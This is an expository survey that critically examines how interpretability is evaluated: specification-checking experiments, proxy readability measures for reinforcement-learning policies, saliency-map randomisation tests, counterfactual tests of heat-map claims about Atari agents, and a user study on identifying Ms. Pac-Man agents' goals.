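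Participants more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28), and scores varied considerably among the 13 people in the most familiar group.

The 13 experienced readers were very confident in their answers, and the researchers could not detect a difference between their confidence when right and when wrong. The group was too small to rule out a modest difference, but even then their confidence would have been a poor guide to whether they were right. The other 49 participants were slightly more confident when they were right, but the gap was too small to be of practical use.

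Siu and colleagues do not treat 45 per cent as an estimate of how well people would check real robots, because everyone was new to the task and people who work with formal methods don't necessarily practise checking specifications by hand. They also reanalysed data from an earlier study in which trained students and researchers decided whether a single sequence of events satisfied a formula. Those participants did better, but their question was easier because they had only one sequence to consider. They too had more trouble when the sequence did not satisfy the formula.

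### Measuring readability with a clock and a file size

Experiments like these are slow, and a researcher who trains reinforcement-learning agents may have thousands of models to compare. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation, and it is usually a neural network. In *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) asked how researchers could measure the interpretability of policies without user studies. Some of these researchers proposed a method a year later in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025). They started with neural networks that others had trained to play games and control simulated robots, then trained about 40,000 simpler policies to imitate the networks' choices. The simpler policies were linear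 formulas, decision trees, trees whose branches test weighted sums, and very small neural networks.

The next step was to rewrite each policy as a plain Python program with every operation written out in order. Kohler and colleagues call this unfolding. One of their examples is a linear policy for a car that has to get up a hill. It calculates a score for each of three actions from the car's position *p* and velocity *v*, and chooses the action with the highest score:

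- push left: 0.969*p* − 30.830*v* + 0.575;
- do nothing: −0.205*p* + 22.592*v* − 0.63;
- push right: −0.763*p* + 8.237*v* + 0.054.

At position −0.5 and velocity 0.02, the scores are about −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the car pushes right. A person with a calculator could check this in a minute or two.

Kohler and colleagues then take two proxy measures from the unfolded program:

- **step inference time**, the number of seconds the program takes to choose one action, which stands in for the effort of working out the action by hand;
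- **policy size**, the number of bytes in the program, which stands in for the effort of reading all of it.

Models count as more interpretable if they take up fewer bytes or choose actions faster. These two measures can disagree, especially about trees. A large tree takes up many bytes, but it can still be fast because the program follows only one path through it to choose an action.

Unfolding matters because ordinary machine-learning software hides most of the work inside optimised routines. When the researchers measured policies without unfolding them, small and large policies of the same type got nearly the same values, but after unfolding, the values differed with policy size.

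Kohler and colleagues claim that this method leads to conclusions similar to those of user studies, but they did not test anyone. They compared their results with earlier findings about types of model, mainly that people understand decision trees more easily than models built from equations, such as linear formulas and neural networks. Their results for step inference time are consistent with this, with trees rated as more interpretable than neural networks. By policy size, however, a network can be rated as more interpretable than a tree with a similar number of parameters.

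Kohler and colleagues also count the reversal as a success, because Lipton had argued that a compact network can be easier to understand as a whole than a very deep tree. However, Lipton had not tested this on readers. If the method gets credit whether trees or networks do better, this comparison could hardly have counted against it.

The earlier findings also apply only loosely to policies. Much of the work that Kohler and colleagues cite is about classification models, and one of the sources is a position paper. Even perfect agreement about types of model would not show whether the measures can be used to tell which of two trees is easier to read, and a researcher choosing between thousands of policies would need to know that.

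The paper's other check compares the measures with how long software takes to prove facts about a policy, for example that a spacecraft near the ground will never push itself downwards. For small neural networks, proofs took much less time when the measures rated the policy as more interpretable. This is useful to anyone who wants to verify a policy by computer, but it isn't evidence about human readers.

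Better evidence for step inference time comes from an experiment on people. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) gave 1,000 participants types of model that researchers usually consider interpretable. They asked participants to run a model on an input, and to work out its prediction after a small change to the input. Participants' accuracy fell as the number of operations needed to run the model rose. The number of operations is close to what Kohler and colleagues measure in seconds, although none of the participants read an agent's policy.

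The evidence for program size is weaker. The specifications in the robot experiment ranged from 17 to 49 symbols, and Siu and colleagues found no clear effect of length on accuracy, only a slight trend towards more errors on longer specifications. The range was narrow, and participants judged what the rules allowed rather than calculating an output.

Both measures also omit differences that a reader would notice at once. Renaming "velocity" to "s[1]" improves a program's size score by shortening it, but makes the program harder to understand. A computer can multiply two decimals about as fast as it can compare them, but most people find the comparison much easier. Step inference time therefore probably understates how much easier a tree is than a formula with the same number of operations.

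The measures are still useful for discarding policies that nobody could read in a reasonable time. But they can't show that someone who reads a short program will notice when it is about to do something wrong. The people who priced flats had a formula with only three numbers, and many missed its mistake.

### Working out an agent's next move

Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, gave people a policy. They trained an agent to play Ms. Pac-Man, a game of collecting pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts, and then fitted a decision tree to the agent's moves. A neural network reduces the screen to 16 numbers, called F1 to F16, which the tree uses to choose an action.

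In the paper's worked example, the tree first tests whether F13 is at most 0.81. F13 is 6.81, so the reader takes the right-hand branch. F7 is 0, below the next threshold of 1.97, and F11 is 11.71, below 20.08, so the reader arrives at action 7.

In the human study, 50 participants did this kind of exercise four times. They received the tree and a game state and had to say which action the tree would choose. The researchers recorded their answers and response times. At the end, participants rated their trust in the tree from 1 (would not rely on it at all) to 5 (would fully rely on it). Qian and colleagues write that the task follows a protocol proposed by Kohler and colleagues, although Kohler and colleagues designed their method to avoid human participants.

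Qian and colleagues present the answers, times and trust ratings as charts, and their text gives no average accuracy, margin of error or statistical test. They still conclude that their method preserves "human comprehensibility and trust". The study had no comparison group, so it could not have supported much of a conclusion even if every answer had been correct. The researchers had also fitted two kinds of formula to the same agent, but no participants read them. The researchers chose the tree partly because it had the clearest rules, so this was a favourable case.

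The task is also narrow. A participant can answer correctly by comparing three numbers with three thresholds, as in the example, without knowing what any of them stands for. F13 might reflect a nearby ghost or a patch of empty maze. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the features have no clear meaning, and the network that computes them is still opaque. Someone could therefore answer all four questions correctly without knowing why the agent turns left. The trust ratings add little evidence of understanding, because people in the robot experiment were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, and a participant who does not know what F13 measures has even less to base a rating on.

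The researchers cut the published tree to three levels to make it legible, but the game scores they report come from the full tree. If participants read the short version, the paper has not shown that one tree is both readable and good at the game. The four questions also don't seem to fit the published tree. They list values only for features 2, 4 and 12, but the tree begins with feature 13. Nearly all of these values are in the hundreds or thousands, while the worked example has values below 12. The participants may have used a different tree or scale, and a reader cannot work out the correct answers from the paper.

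A better study could use other trees from the same paper. Qian and colleagues also fitted trees to agents that land a simulated spacecraft, where the inputs are physical quantities such as height, speed and angle. The rule along one path of such a tree is to fire the main engine when the craft is falling quickly and not rotating much in one direction. Participants who read that tree could predict the next action, and could also judge whether the rule makes sense and when it would crash the spacecraft.

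## Heat maps tested by changing the network and the game

Even the decision tree for Ms. Pac-Man depended on a neural network that nobody could interpret. Researchers often use heat maps to explain networks that process images. These maps can be very convincing, since many of them highlight the bird in a photograph of a bird. To test whether the maps are faithful, researchers have changed the network, or the game an agent is playing, and checked whether the map responded as it should.

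### Computing a heat map

The simplest heat maps use the gradient. An image classifier gives each possible label a score, and the gradient measures how much that score would rise or fall if a pixel became slightly brighter. Take a tiny model with only two pixels:

score = 3*x*₁ − 0.5*x*₂.

Making the first pixel brighter by 0.1 raises the score by 0.3, while brightening the second by the same amount lowers it by 0.05. The gradient is (3, −0.5), so the map colours the first pixel six times as strongly as the second. In a deep network the gradient differs from image to image, but one backward pass through the layers calculates it for every pixel.

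A gradient describes only tiny changes. When a network is already sure that it has a bird in front of it, a slightly brighter pixel may leave the score where it was, even if the pixel belongs to the beak. Raw gradient maps also tend to look speckled. Researchers have developed several variants to deal with these problems:

- **Gradient × input** multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value.
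- **Integrated gradients** fades the image in from a blank one. It multiplies each pixel's total change by its average gradient along the way.
- **Guided backpropagation** sets negative values to zero on the way back through the layers, which gives cleaner pictures.
- **GradCAM** uses the gradient at a late layer of the network instead of at the pixels, which gives a coarse map. Guided GradCAM multiplies this map by the one from guided backpropagation to add detail.

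In 2017, Greydanus and colleagues used blurring, which needs no gradient, to make heat maps for agents that play Atari video games. The computer blurs one small patch of the screen, runs the network again and records how much the network's scores for the possible actions change. It then restores that patch and blurs another, until it has covered the screen. Suppose an agent's score for "move left" is 2.0. If blurring the ball reduces the score to 0.7, the patch with the ball gets a value of 1.3. If blurring a patch of empty background makes no difference, that patch gets 0 and stays dark. A related method covers a whole object, such as an enemy, with the background colour.

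### Scrambling the weights and the labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) starts from the requirement that a map that faithfully explains what a network has learned should differ from the map for a network that has learned nothing. Suppose an engineer wants to know why her network mistakes one species of bird for another. A map that would look the same if her network had random weights can't help her, because it doesn't depend on what the network learned.

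In their weight test, they replaced the weights of Inception v3, a network that recognises objects in photographs, with random numbers. They worked from the output back to the input in 17 steps, computing a new map of the same photograph after each step. They also scrambled one layer at a time while leaving the others alone, and repeated the tests on smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and items of clothing.

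The researchers used several measures to compare the maps. One was rank correlation, which ranks the pixels in each map by importance and compares the two rankings. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The researchers calculated it both with and without the plus and minus signs that distinguish evidence for a label from evidence against it.

Gradient maps and GradCAM maps changed when the network's weights were randomized, so those methods passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. Integrated gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. After several blocks of the network had been randomized, a viewer could still make out the bird in their maps, and the rank correlation with the original maps remained high if the signs of the values were ignored. When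 the signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as randomization began.

For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 0 might be labelled 7. They trained a network on this data until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of the false labels, but it did no better than guessing on new images. They then compared the heat maps for this network with those for a network trained on the correct labels. If a method gives the same map for both networks, it cannot be explaining how images relate to their labels, such as how a CT scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

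Gradient and GradCAM maps again changed substantially. Guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still marked most of the digit as evidence for the label. Integrated gradients and gradient × input also kept the shape of the digit. An analyst who saw only these maps could easily mistake them for those of a properly trained network.

### Why the maps still look right

Maps from guided backpropagation closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network or training data. An edge detector run on a photograph of a bird draws the bird's outline, which is roughly where a viewer expects the network to find its evidence. Someone who already believes the network recognises birds by their shape will probably take the outline as confirmation.

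Adebayo and colleagues show how such outlines can appear without any learning, using a network with a single layer. The network moves a 3-by-3 grid of weights *w* across a grey image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. Let *a* be 1 at positions where the result is positive (or exactly zero) and 0 elsewhere. Away from the border, the gradient at pixel (*i*, *j*) is then

Σ *a*(*i*+*k*, *j*+*l*) · *w*(*k*, *l*), with *k* and *l* each running from −1 to 1.

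In an evenly grey area, *a* has the same value at all nine positions, so every pixel gets the same gradient, which is either the sum of the nine weights or zero. Where dark meets light, *a* can be 1 at some positions and 0 at others. This changes the gradient there and makes the edge visible in the map, even when the weights are random.

Multiplying the gradient by the input keeps the background of the heat map blank. Handwritten digits in these datasets sit on a black background, where every pixel has the value 0, so the product there is 0 whatever the gradient is. Only the digit can light up. Viewers recognize its shape at once and easily miss that the signs inside it have become random.

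### Objections to the randomisation tests

Much of the later debate was about whether guided backpropagation should have failed the test. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a digit contains only the digit. A map of the trained network should highlight the digit, and a map of a random network might reasonably do so too. The two maps could then be alike because of the task, even if the method is sensitive to the network.

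Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the maps for a trained network and a random one should differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name the object that belonged to a particular group of five, in this case the espresso. It was right about 77 per cent of the time. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for this network but both objects for a random one, so it passed the weight test, as did the plain gradient. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer either method, and that it may be so easy to pass that it can't distinguish between methods.

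The experiments show that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. The researchers present the results mainly as example maps, which is less of a problem than usual because they knew which object mattered. An engineer with an ordinary photograph does not know this, and her map might have looked the same with random weights, so she should not rely on it alone.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, object to using the weight test to rank methods. Maps score well on the test by changing, and a map of pure noise changes completely every time. They prove that uncorrelated noise gets close to the best possible score on SSIM, one of the similarity measures that Adebayo and colleagues used. Gradients in deep networks are often noisy, so noise may explain part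 of the good scores of gradient maps.

They also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same when only the upper layers' weights are randomised. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the lake cannot affect the output, so it should remain dark in the map. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay important. Suppose two groups have the same number of units, but one has activations five times as large. By the formula that Binder and colleagues derive, when random weights give the stronger group a positive total effect on the next unit, the weaker group has only about a 6 per cent chance of having a larger effect. Some networks have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged, so randomising that layer's weights may barely alter the output.

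Binder and colleagues compared the weight test with another test of faithfulness. On 1,000 photographs, they blurred the 30 regions that each map ranked highest and measured how much the network's score fell. Guided backpropagation did clearly better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients on this test, although it had done worse on the weight test. As with the measures that Shanklin and colleagues compared, the result depends on the test. Binder and colleagues accept that blurring is also flawed, because it produces images unlike any in the training data.

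The argument about lower layers is convincing for partly scrambled networks, but it can't explain why guided backpropagation gave almost the same map after Adebayo and colleagues had scrambled every layer. Yona and Greenfeld's point about the task could explain this result. Binder and colleagues don't dispute that a map should respond to changes in the model. They recommend using the test only to detect whether scrambling changes a map at all, not to compare two methods that both pass.

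Other results depended on how researchers prepared the maps. Binder and colleagues cite Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who found that integrated gradients passes the weight test if the maps keep their signs. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that scrambling the weights changed the maps from every method that, unlike guided backpropagation, leaves the gradients unmodified on the backward pass.

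Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the weight test in two ways. In one version, they averaged the maps from 50 slightly noisy copies of each image before making the comparison, so that a method would gain less from being noisy. They also scrambled the network from the input upwards. The other version scrambles the whole network at once and measures complexity, which is high when the values in a map are spread out as they would be in noise:

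score = (complexity after scrambling − complexity before) ÷ complexity before.

If complexity rises from 2.0 to 2.5, the score is 0.25. A higher score is better because a map of a random network should contain less information.

Averaging reduced the gap between the best and worst methods only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. Gradient maps had therefore benefited from noise, but this kind of noise explains only a small part of the differences between methods. On the complexity test, none of the ten methods was consistently the best across four combinations of network and dataset. No method's maps became as random as maps of a fully random network should be, and Hedström and colleagues conclude that all ten methods perform poorly in absolute terms.

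### The tests in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the weight test routinely. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the original procedure to a new type of image classifier and takes low similarity between maps as evidence that the maps highlight what the model uses. This conclusion is too strong because Binder and colleagues had shown that noise would also produce low similarity.

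*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) is more cautious, calling the test a "complementary diagnostic tool" and citing its known shortcomings. It reports a poor result for one of its own methods, SplitLRP. Scrambling the last three layers of a network left the rank correlation with the original maps at about 1.00, while SSIM was only about 0.45 to 0.56. Reporting SSIM alone could have made this look like a fairly good result.

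Researchers have also compared trained networks with random ones on tasks that don't involve images. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) examines neural networks that plan delivery routes. Its researchers altered the stop that an explanation ranked as most important and counted how often the network then changed its decision. Trained networks did so in roughly half of the steps. But one type of network, called ATT, did so only about 1.7 times as often after training as with random weights, compared with 3.5 times or more for other types. Part of what the explanation marked as important for ATT therefore came from the network's design rather than its training.

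*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) includes a reporting checklist for explanations that assign importance to inputs. The paper recommends that researchers report at least one of the two randomisation tests, as well as separate measures of faithfulness and stability. It also says that a method that barely responds to a model's weights should not be the only support for a strong claim about that model's reasoning.

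*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies this test most widely. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. They found apparent brain activity because they had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests. The paper collects similar findings about AI models. Researchers have obtained plausible explanations of random networks using heat maps, sparse autoencoders and methods that search for the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour.

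The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on the trained network and on many copies with random weights. If training made no difference, the chance that the trained network would give a stronger result than all of 20 random copies would be 1 in 21, or just under 5 per cent. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this comparison a low bar, since two incompatible explanations of the same trained network could both clear it. It also suggests milder controls, such as scrambling only one block or using a half-trained network, because different controls rule out different mistakes.

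### Claims about game-playing agents

Scrambling a network tests a heat-map method in general, but researchers who publish a heat map usually also make a claim about a particular model, which needs its own test. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined such claims about reinforcement-learning agents. Among 90 papers, they found 11 that used heat maps to support explanations of agents playing Atari or racing games, with 46 claims in total.

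All 46 treated the highlighted areas as what the agent was focusing on. Forty (87 per cent) also proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour. Only three of the 46 (7 per cent) had additional experimental evidence. In one of these three, Annasamy and Sycara suspected that an agent had memorised its routes through Ms. Pac-Man, so they put an extra pellet beside a familiar route. The agent ignored it and carried on as before, which supported their suspicion.

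Many other claims were hard to test. Zahavy and colleagues wrote that an agent in a submarine game had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy and shot at it. Yang and colleagues wrote that an agent in a racing game "celebrates in advance" when it is close to its goal. The recorded behaviour would fit these stories and many others, and it is unclear what behaviour would prove them wrong.

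To make such claims falsifiable, Atrey and colleagues recommend a template:

{concept set *X*} is salient ⟹ agent has learned {representation *R*} resulting in {behaviour *B*}.

Here "salient" means highlighted in the map. A researcher specifies which objects the map highlights, what the agent is supposed to have learned about them, and what it does as a result. She can then change the objects in a way that should not matter if the claim is true, and check whether the map still highlights them. The check on the bank's explanation followed the same logic by changing the applicant's income and keeping everything else the same.

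Blurring part of a screen creates an image that the game could never produce, and nobody knows how a network should respond to it. To change the screen, Atrey and colleagues instead used ToyBox, a version of several Atari games in which an experimenter can set the position of every object. The game then draws the screen in the normal way. They trained one standard agent for each of two games and computed three kinds of map: gradient maps, blur maps, and object maps, which are made by covering whole objects.

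### Moving the bricks in Breakout

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. A good way to score is to knock a tunnel through the wall so the ball can reach the bricks at the top. People had often said that agents learn to aim at such tunnels, and when Atrey and colleagues trained an agent, its blur map did highlight the tunnel brightly.

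The claim in the template is that the bricks are salient because the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel and therefore moves the paddle to send the ball there. If this is right, the bright area should follow the tunnel when it is moved a little to the left, since it is still a tunnel.

The tunnel became less bright on the heat map when the researchers moved the bricks to the left, and brighter when they moved them to the right. The paddle was on the right, so the agent might have been responding to the distance between the paddle and the tunnel. To check this, the researchers also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern did not return. It also did not return when they mirrored the bricks alone, or the bricks, ball and paddle together. The highlighting depended on where the tunnel was on the screen.

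The result refutes the general claim that this agent's heat maps highlight tunnels because they are tunnels. A narrower claim could still be true, since the agent may have learned to aim at a tunnel where it usually digs one. The experiment also measured only the maps, not where the agent sent the ball. Atrey and colleagues present the results as charts without a statistical test, but one clear exception is enough to disprove an explanation that should hold for any tunnel.

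### Changing the score and the enemies in Amidar

In Amidar, a game resembling Pac-Man, the player has to travel along every passage of a board while avoiding five enemies. The heat maps often highlighted the score display as brightly as the player's figure, which is odd because people don't need to see their score to play. Atrey and colleagues tested the hypothesis that the agent had learned to follow similar paths in every game and so used the score as a guide to its position.

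They changed the displayed number in four ways and ran 50 games for each, measuring the agent's reward and the brightness of the score over the first 1,000 steps. The reward fell by different amounts, usually because the agent died early. The score nevertheless stayed about as bright as in a normal game. For each change, the researchers calculated the correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness:

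| Change to the displayed score | Object maps | Blur maps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 |
| Random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 |
| Starts at 3,000 and counts down | 0.119 | −0.09 |

All the correlations are weak. Even for the largest, 0.274, brightness accounts for less than 8 per cent of the variation in reward. The main text says that all but one of the correlations for object maps were statistically insignificant, but the appendix lists three of the four as significant. Some of the correlation may be artificial, because the researchers set brightness to zero once an agent had died, and a dead agent earns no more reward.

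The maps correctly indicated that the agent depended on the displayed score, since changing the score harmed its play. But they gave almost no clue to how the agent used the score, because brightness stayed much the same whether it played well or badly.

Atrey and colleagues also noticed, while watching games, that enemies seemed to become brighter as they approached the player. They hypothesized that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies in order to avoid them. They recorded 1,000 frames and compared each enemy's brightness with its distance from the player. They then moved the enemies closer or further away. In the table, a negative correlation means that closer enemies were brighter.

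| Enemy | Object maps, observed | Object maps, enemies moved | Blur maps, observed | Blur maps, enemies moved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

Atrey and colleagues conclude that distance and brightness were unrelated in object maps. This is roughly right, except for enemy 4. The correlation of −0.298 reported for enemy 2 looks like a misprint for −0.03, because the paper gives it a p-value of 0.35, and a correlation of −0.298 over 1,000 frames could not have a p-value that high.

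In the blur maps of the recorded game, each of the five enemies was a little brighter when it was closer to the player, and this is very unlikely to be due to chance. When the researchers moved the enemies, a clear effect remained only for enemy 1, so distance probably didn't make most of the enemies brighter. For instance, the enemies may have come close to the player mostly in certain parts of the board, and the network may have responded to those places. The experiment had fewer measurements for the other four enemies, so it could have missed a weak effect.

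Atrey and colleagues recommend using heat maps for exploration, to suggest hypotheses about an agent that experiments must then test. Such experiments can show that an explanation is unfaithful, but not that anyone understands it. A map might mark exactly the pixels an agent depends on and still leave a viewer unable to predict the agent's next move. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* excludes studies of human understanding from its statistical framework for the same reason.

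## Lay viewers asked what a game-playing agent is trying to do

A heat map explains one decision at a time, but a game-playing agent makes thousands, and the person responsible for it usually wants to know what goal they serve. When an agent in Ms. Pac-Man turns left, it may be going for dots or running away from a ghost. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations help lay people tell such goals apart. The researchers trained agents on different goals, so they knew the right answer for each, and asked 100 people to name the goal.

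### Four goals and four kinds of explanation

The rewards in a game are numbers that the agent receives as it plays. Towers and colleagues used the same game for every agent and changed only the rewards:

- **Eat dots:** +1 for each dot.
- **Eat energy pills and ghosts:** +1 for each energy pill, and +1 for each ghost the agent eats while a pill has turned the ghosts blue.
- **Survive:** +0.5 for every time step the agent stays alive.
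- **Lose a life:** −0.5 for every time step the agent stays alive, so it does best by dying quickly.

The researchers included losing a life as a goal, even though no sensible player would try to do it. Someone debugging an agent has to be able to notice absurd behaviour as well as sensible behaviour.

They compared four kinds of explanation:

- **A video of a similar past situation**, taken from the agent's training, shows what the agent went on to do.
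- **Forecast rewards** are a chart of the reward the agent expects at each of the next 40 time steps, with a summary in words.
- **The next action in words** is a sentence that says which way the agent will move.
- **A heat map** of the screen explains only the next action.

For each kind of explanation, the researchers paired each of 20 game screens with all four agents, making 80 questions. The screen alone therefore gave no clue to the agent's goal. Someone who ignored the explanations would be right 25 per cent of the time on average, even if they answered "survive" to every question.

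The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. They lived in North America or the UK, spoke English as their first language and had finished at least secondary school. After some comprehension questions, each person answered four questions for each kind of explanation, in random order. They earned £5 each, and half finished within about 14 minutes.

### Which explanations beat guessing

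| Explanation | Reported accuracy | Correct answers out of 400 | People with 3 or 4 right out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Video of a similar past situation | 53.0% | 213 | 44 |
| Forecast rewards | 34.9% | 140 | 9 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 115 | 8 |
| Heat map | 22.5% | 91 | 5 |
| Expected from guessing | 25% | 100 | 5 |

The percentages and the counts come from different parts of the paper and differ very slightly. Towers and colleagues state in their abstract that only one explanation, the video, achieved better than random accuracy. Their own numbers don't support this for forecast rewards. If people guess on 400 independent questions, the standard error of their accuracy is

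√(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 400) ≈ 2.2 percentage points.

Accuracy with forecast rewards was 10 points above guessing, or about 4.6 standard errors. Researchers usually treat a difference of two standard errors as unlikely to be chance. The 400 answers were not fully independent, because each person gave four. In the worst case, each person's four answers would be all right or all wrong, so there would effectively be only 100 observations. The standard error would then be 4.3 points, and accuracy would still be 2.3 standard errors above guessing.

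The worst case, in which each person gets either all four answers right or all four wrong, is also far from what happened. In that case, 35 people would have had all four right and 65 would have had none, but only 13 had none right and at most nine had all four. The figure of 4.6 is therefore closer to the truth.

Later in the paper, Towers and colleagues make the narrower claim that participants clearly beat guessing on every goal only when shown the video. With forecast rewards, participants were right 50.5 per cent of the time about the agent trying to lose a life, but the researchers describe accuracy on the other three goals as close to random. They point out that "lose a life" was the only goal with negative rewards, so a participant could identify it from the minus signs without understanding the rest of the forecast.

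Most of the gain came from the agent that wanted to die, which accounted for about 25 of the 40 correct answers beyond what guessing would give. On the other three goals, participants were right about 30 per cent of the time. This is two standard errors above guessing and could be a small real benefit or luck. Surprisingly, half the answers about the dying agent were wrong, even though the sign alone was enough to identify it.

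Guessing may be too easy a comparison. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) recommends that every study include a condition with no explanation, and suggests that a plain description of the agent's next action can sometimes serve this purpose. Forecast rewards raised accuracy by about 6 points compared with that description, with a margin of error of about the same size. The video raised it by 24 points, much too large a difference to be chance.

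When people saw the agent's next action described in words, they identified the surviving agent 46.5 per cent of the time. But they answered "survive" 144 times out of 400, and only about a third of those answers were right. Towers and colleagues suspect that people would rather believe an agent is trying to live or eat dots than trying to die. A preference like this raises accuracy on one goal and lowers it on the others, so the overall figure is more reliable than the figure for any single goal.

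For heat maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. When people looked at maps of the agent whose goal was to die, for example, they most often said it was trying to eat dots. Towers and colleagues take this as a sign that people consistently misread the maps, perhaps because people and networks treat different parts of the screen as important. That may be so, but if everyone had guessed at random, there would still have been about a one in three chance of the most common answer being wrong for all four goals.

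Even with the video, people were wrong almost half the time. They recognised the agent that ate pills and ghosts in 69 per cent of cases, but the agent that ate dots in only about 41 per cent. Slightly more people thought the agent that ate dots was after pills and ghosts than gave the right answer. The two goals lead to similar play, since both agents go around the maze eating things.

The video's success is also weak evidence about explanations of how a network decides, because a video shows what an agent does, and a developer can record one without any explanation method. No group in the study watched ordinary footage of the agents, so nobody knows whether finding a similar situation from training made any difference.

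The choice of task also affected the ranking. Towers and colleagues had developed the video and forecast methods themselves, and a question about long-term goals suits methods that show the future. If the question had been which way the agent would move next, the sentence stating the next action would have scored close to 100 per cent. The ranking therefore applies to recognising goals, not to explanations in general.

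The ground truth is also somewhat uncertain. The researchers know which rewards each agent trained on, but an agent can learn something slightly different from what its rewards encourage. Towers and colleagues noticed that their agents sometimes made moves that served their own goals poorly. If an agent trained to survive had mostly learned to follow dots, a faithful explanation would lead people to answer "eat dots", which would be marked wrong.

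### Confidence and the feeling of understanding

After each answer, participants rated their confidence on a five-point scale. After each kind of explanation, they rated from 1 to 5 how well it helped them understand the agent's goal. The table combines the two highest levels of confidence.

| Explanation | Confident answers | Accuracy of those answers | Average rating for understanding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
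| Video of a similar past situation | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Next action in words | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Heat map | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |
| Forecast rewards | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |

Across all four explanations, people were confident in 859 of their 1,600 answers. These confident answers were only slightly more likely to be right than the others, at about 38 per cent compared with 31 per cent. When the explanation gave the next action in words, the answers people were very confident in were the least accurate, with 21 per cent right.

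People's ratings of their own understanding were also a poor guide to their accuracy. They felt they understood the text description of the next action almost as well as the video, but they were right about half as often with the text. Forecast rewards got the lowest rating, but people's answers were second most accurate with them. Towers and colleagues conclude that researchers should not rely on such ratings to judge whether people can use an explanation.

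That conclusion is sound, but their finding of little or no correlation needs some care. When an explanation tells people nothing about the goal, all of them are guessing, and confidence cannot separate the lucky guesses from the unlucky ones. Each person also answered only four questions per explanation, which makes individual scores very noisy and hides any modest relationship. The video is the fairest test because people learned something from it, and there confidence did help. Accuracy rose from 31 per cent for answers that people called "unconfident" to 60 per cent for "very confident" ones. (Five answers marked "very unconfident" did better still, but five is too few to mean much.)

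So people had some sense of when the video had helped them, but not of when an explanation was useless. They were confident in nearly half of the answers they based on heat maps, even though their accuracy with heat maps was no better than guessing. Such misplaced confidence is more dangerous than confusion, because a confident developer may release the agent instead of looking for more evidence.

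From ratings alone, the researchers would have correctly picked the video as the best of the four, but the next action in words would have looked nearly as good, and forecast rewards would have ranked below heat maps. They needed the questions about goals to know which of these results to believe. Many papers would report average ratings between 3 and 3.6 as a success.

Ratings and accuracy sometimes agree. In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022) asked 81 online participants to predict whether an agent would go up or down on its way to a green square. One coloured shape was dangerous, and participants had to work out which. The researchers rigged the first round so that everyone guessed wrong, then showed different explanations to different groups. One group read sentences such as "going up feels safer", which also named the dangerous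 shape, and 86 per cent of them were right in both of the next two rounds, compared with 55 per cent of people who saw only what the agent did.

The same group gave its explanations the highest ratings on every question except trust. But the sentences in this study more or less contained the answer, so people who found them clear would almost certainly be able to use them. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, people had to infer the goal from indirect evidence and could easily believe they had succeeded when they had not. Each group also had only about 20 people, and only the difference from the group without explanations was statistically significant.

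### Earlier tests with students

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* by Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), which introduced the blurring method, included one of the first tests of heat maps for game-playing agents. The researchers trained two Breakout agents to copy an expert player. One agent saw an added row of pixels at the top of the screen that showed the expert's move. The other saw random pixels there and had to learn from the game itself. Both played well, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching.

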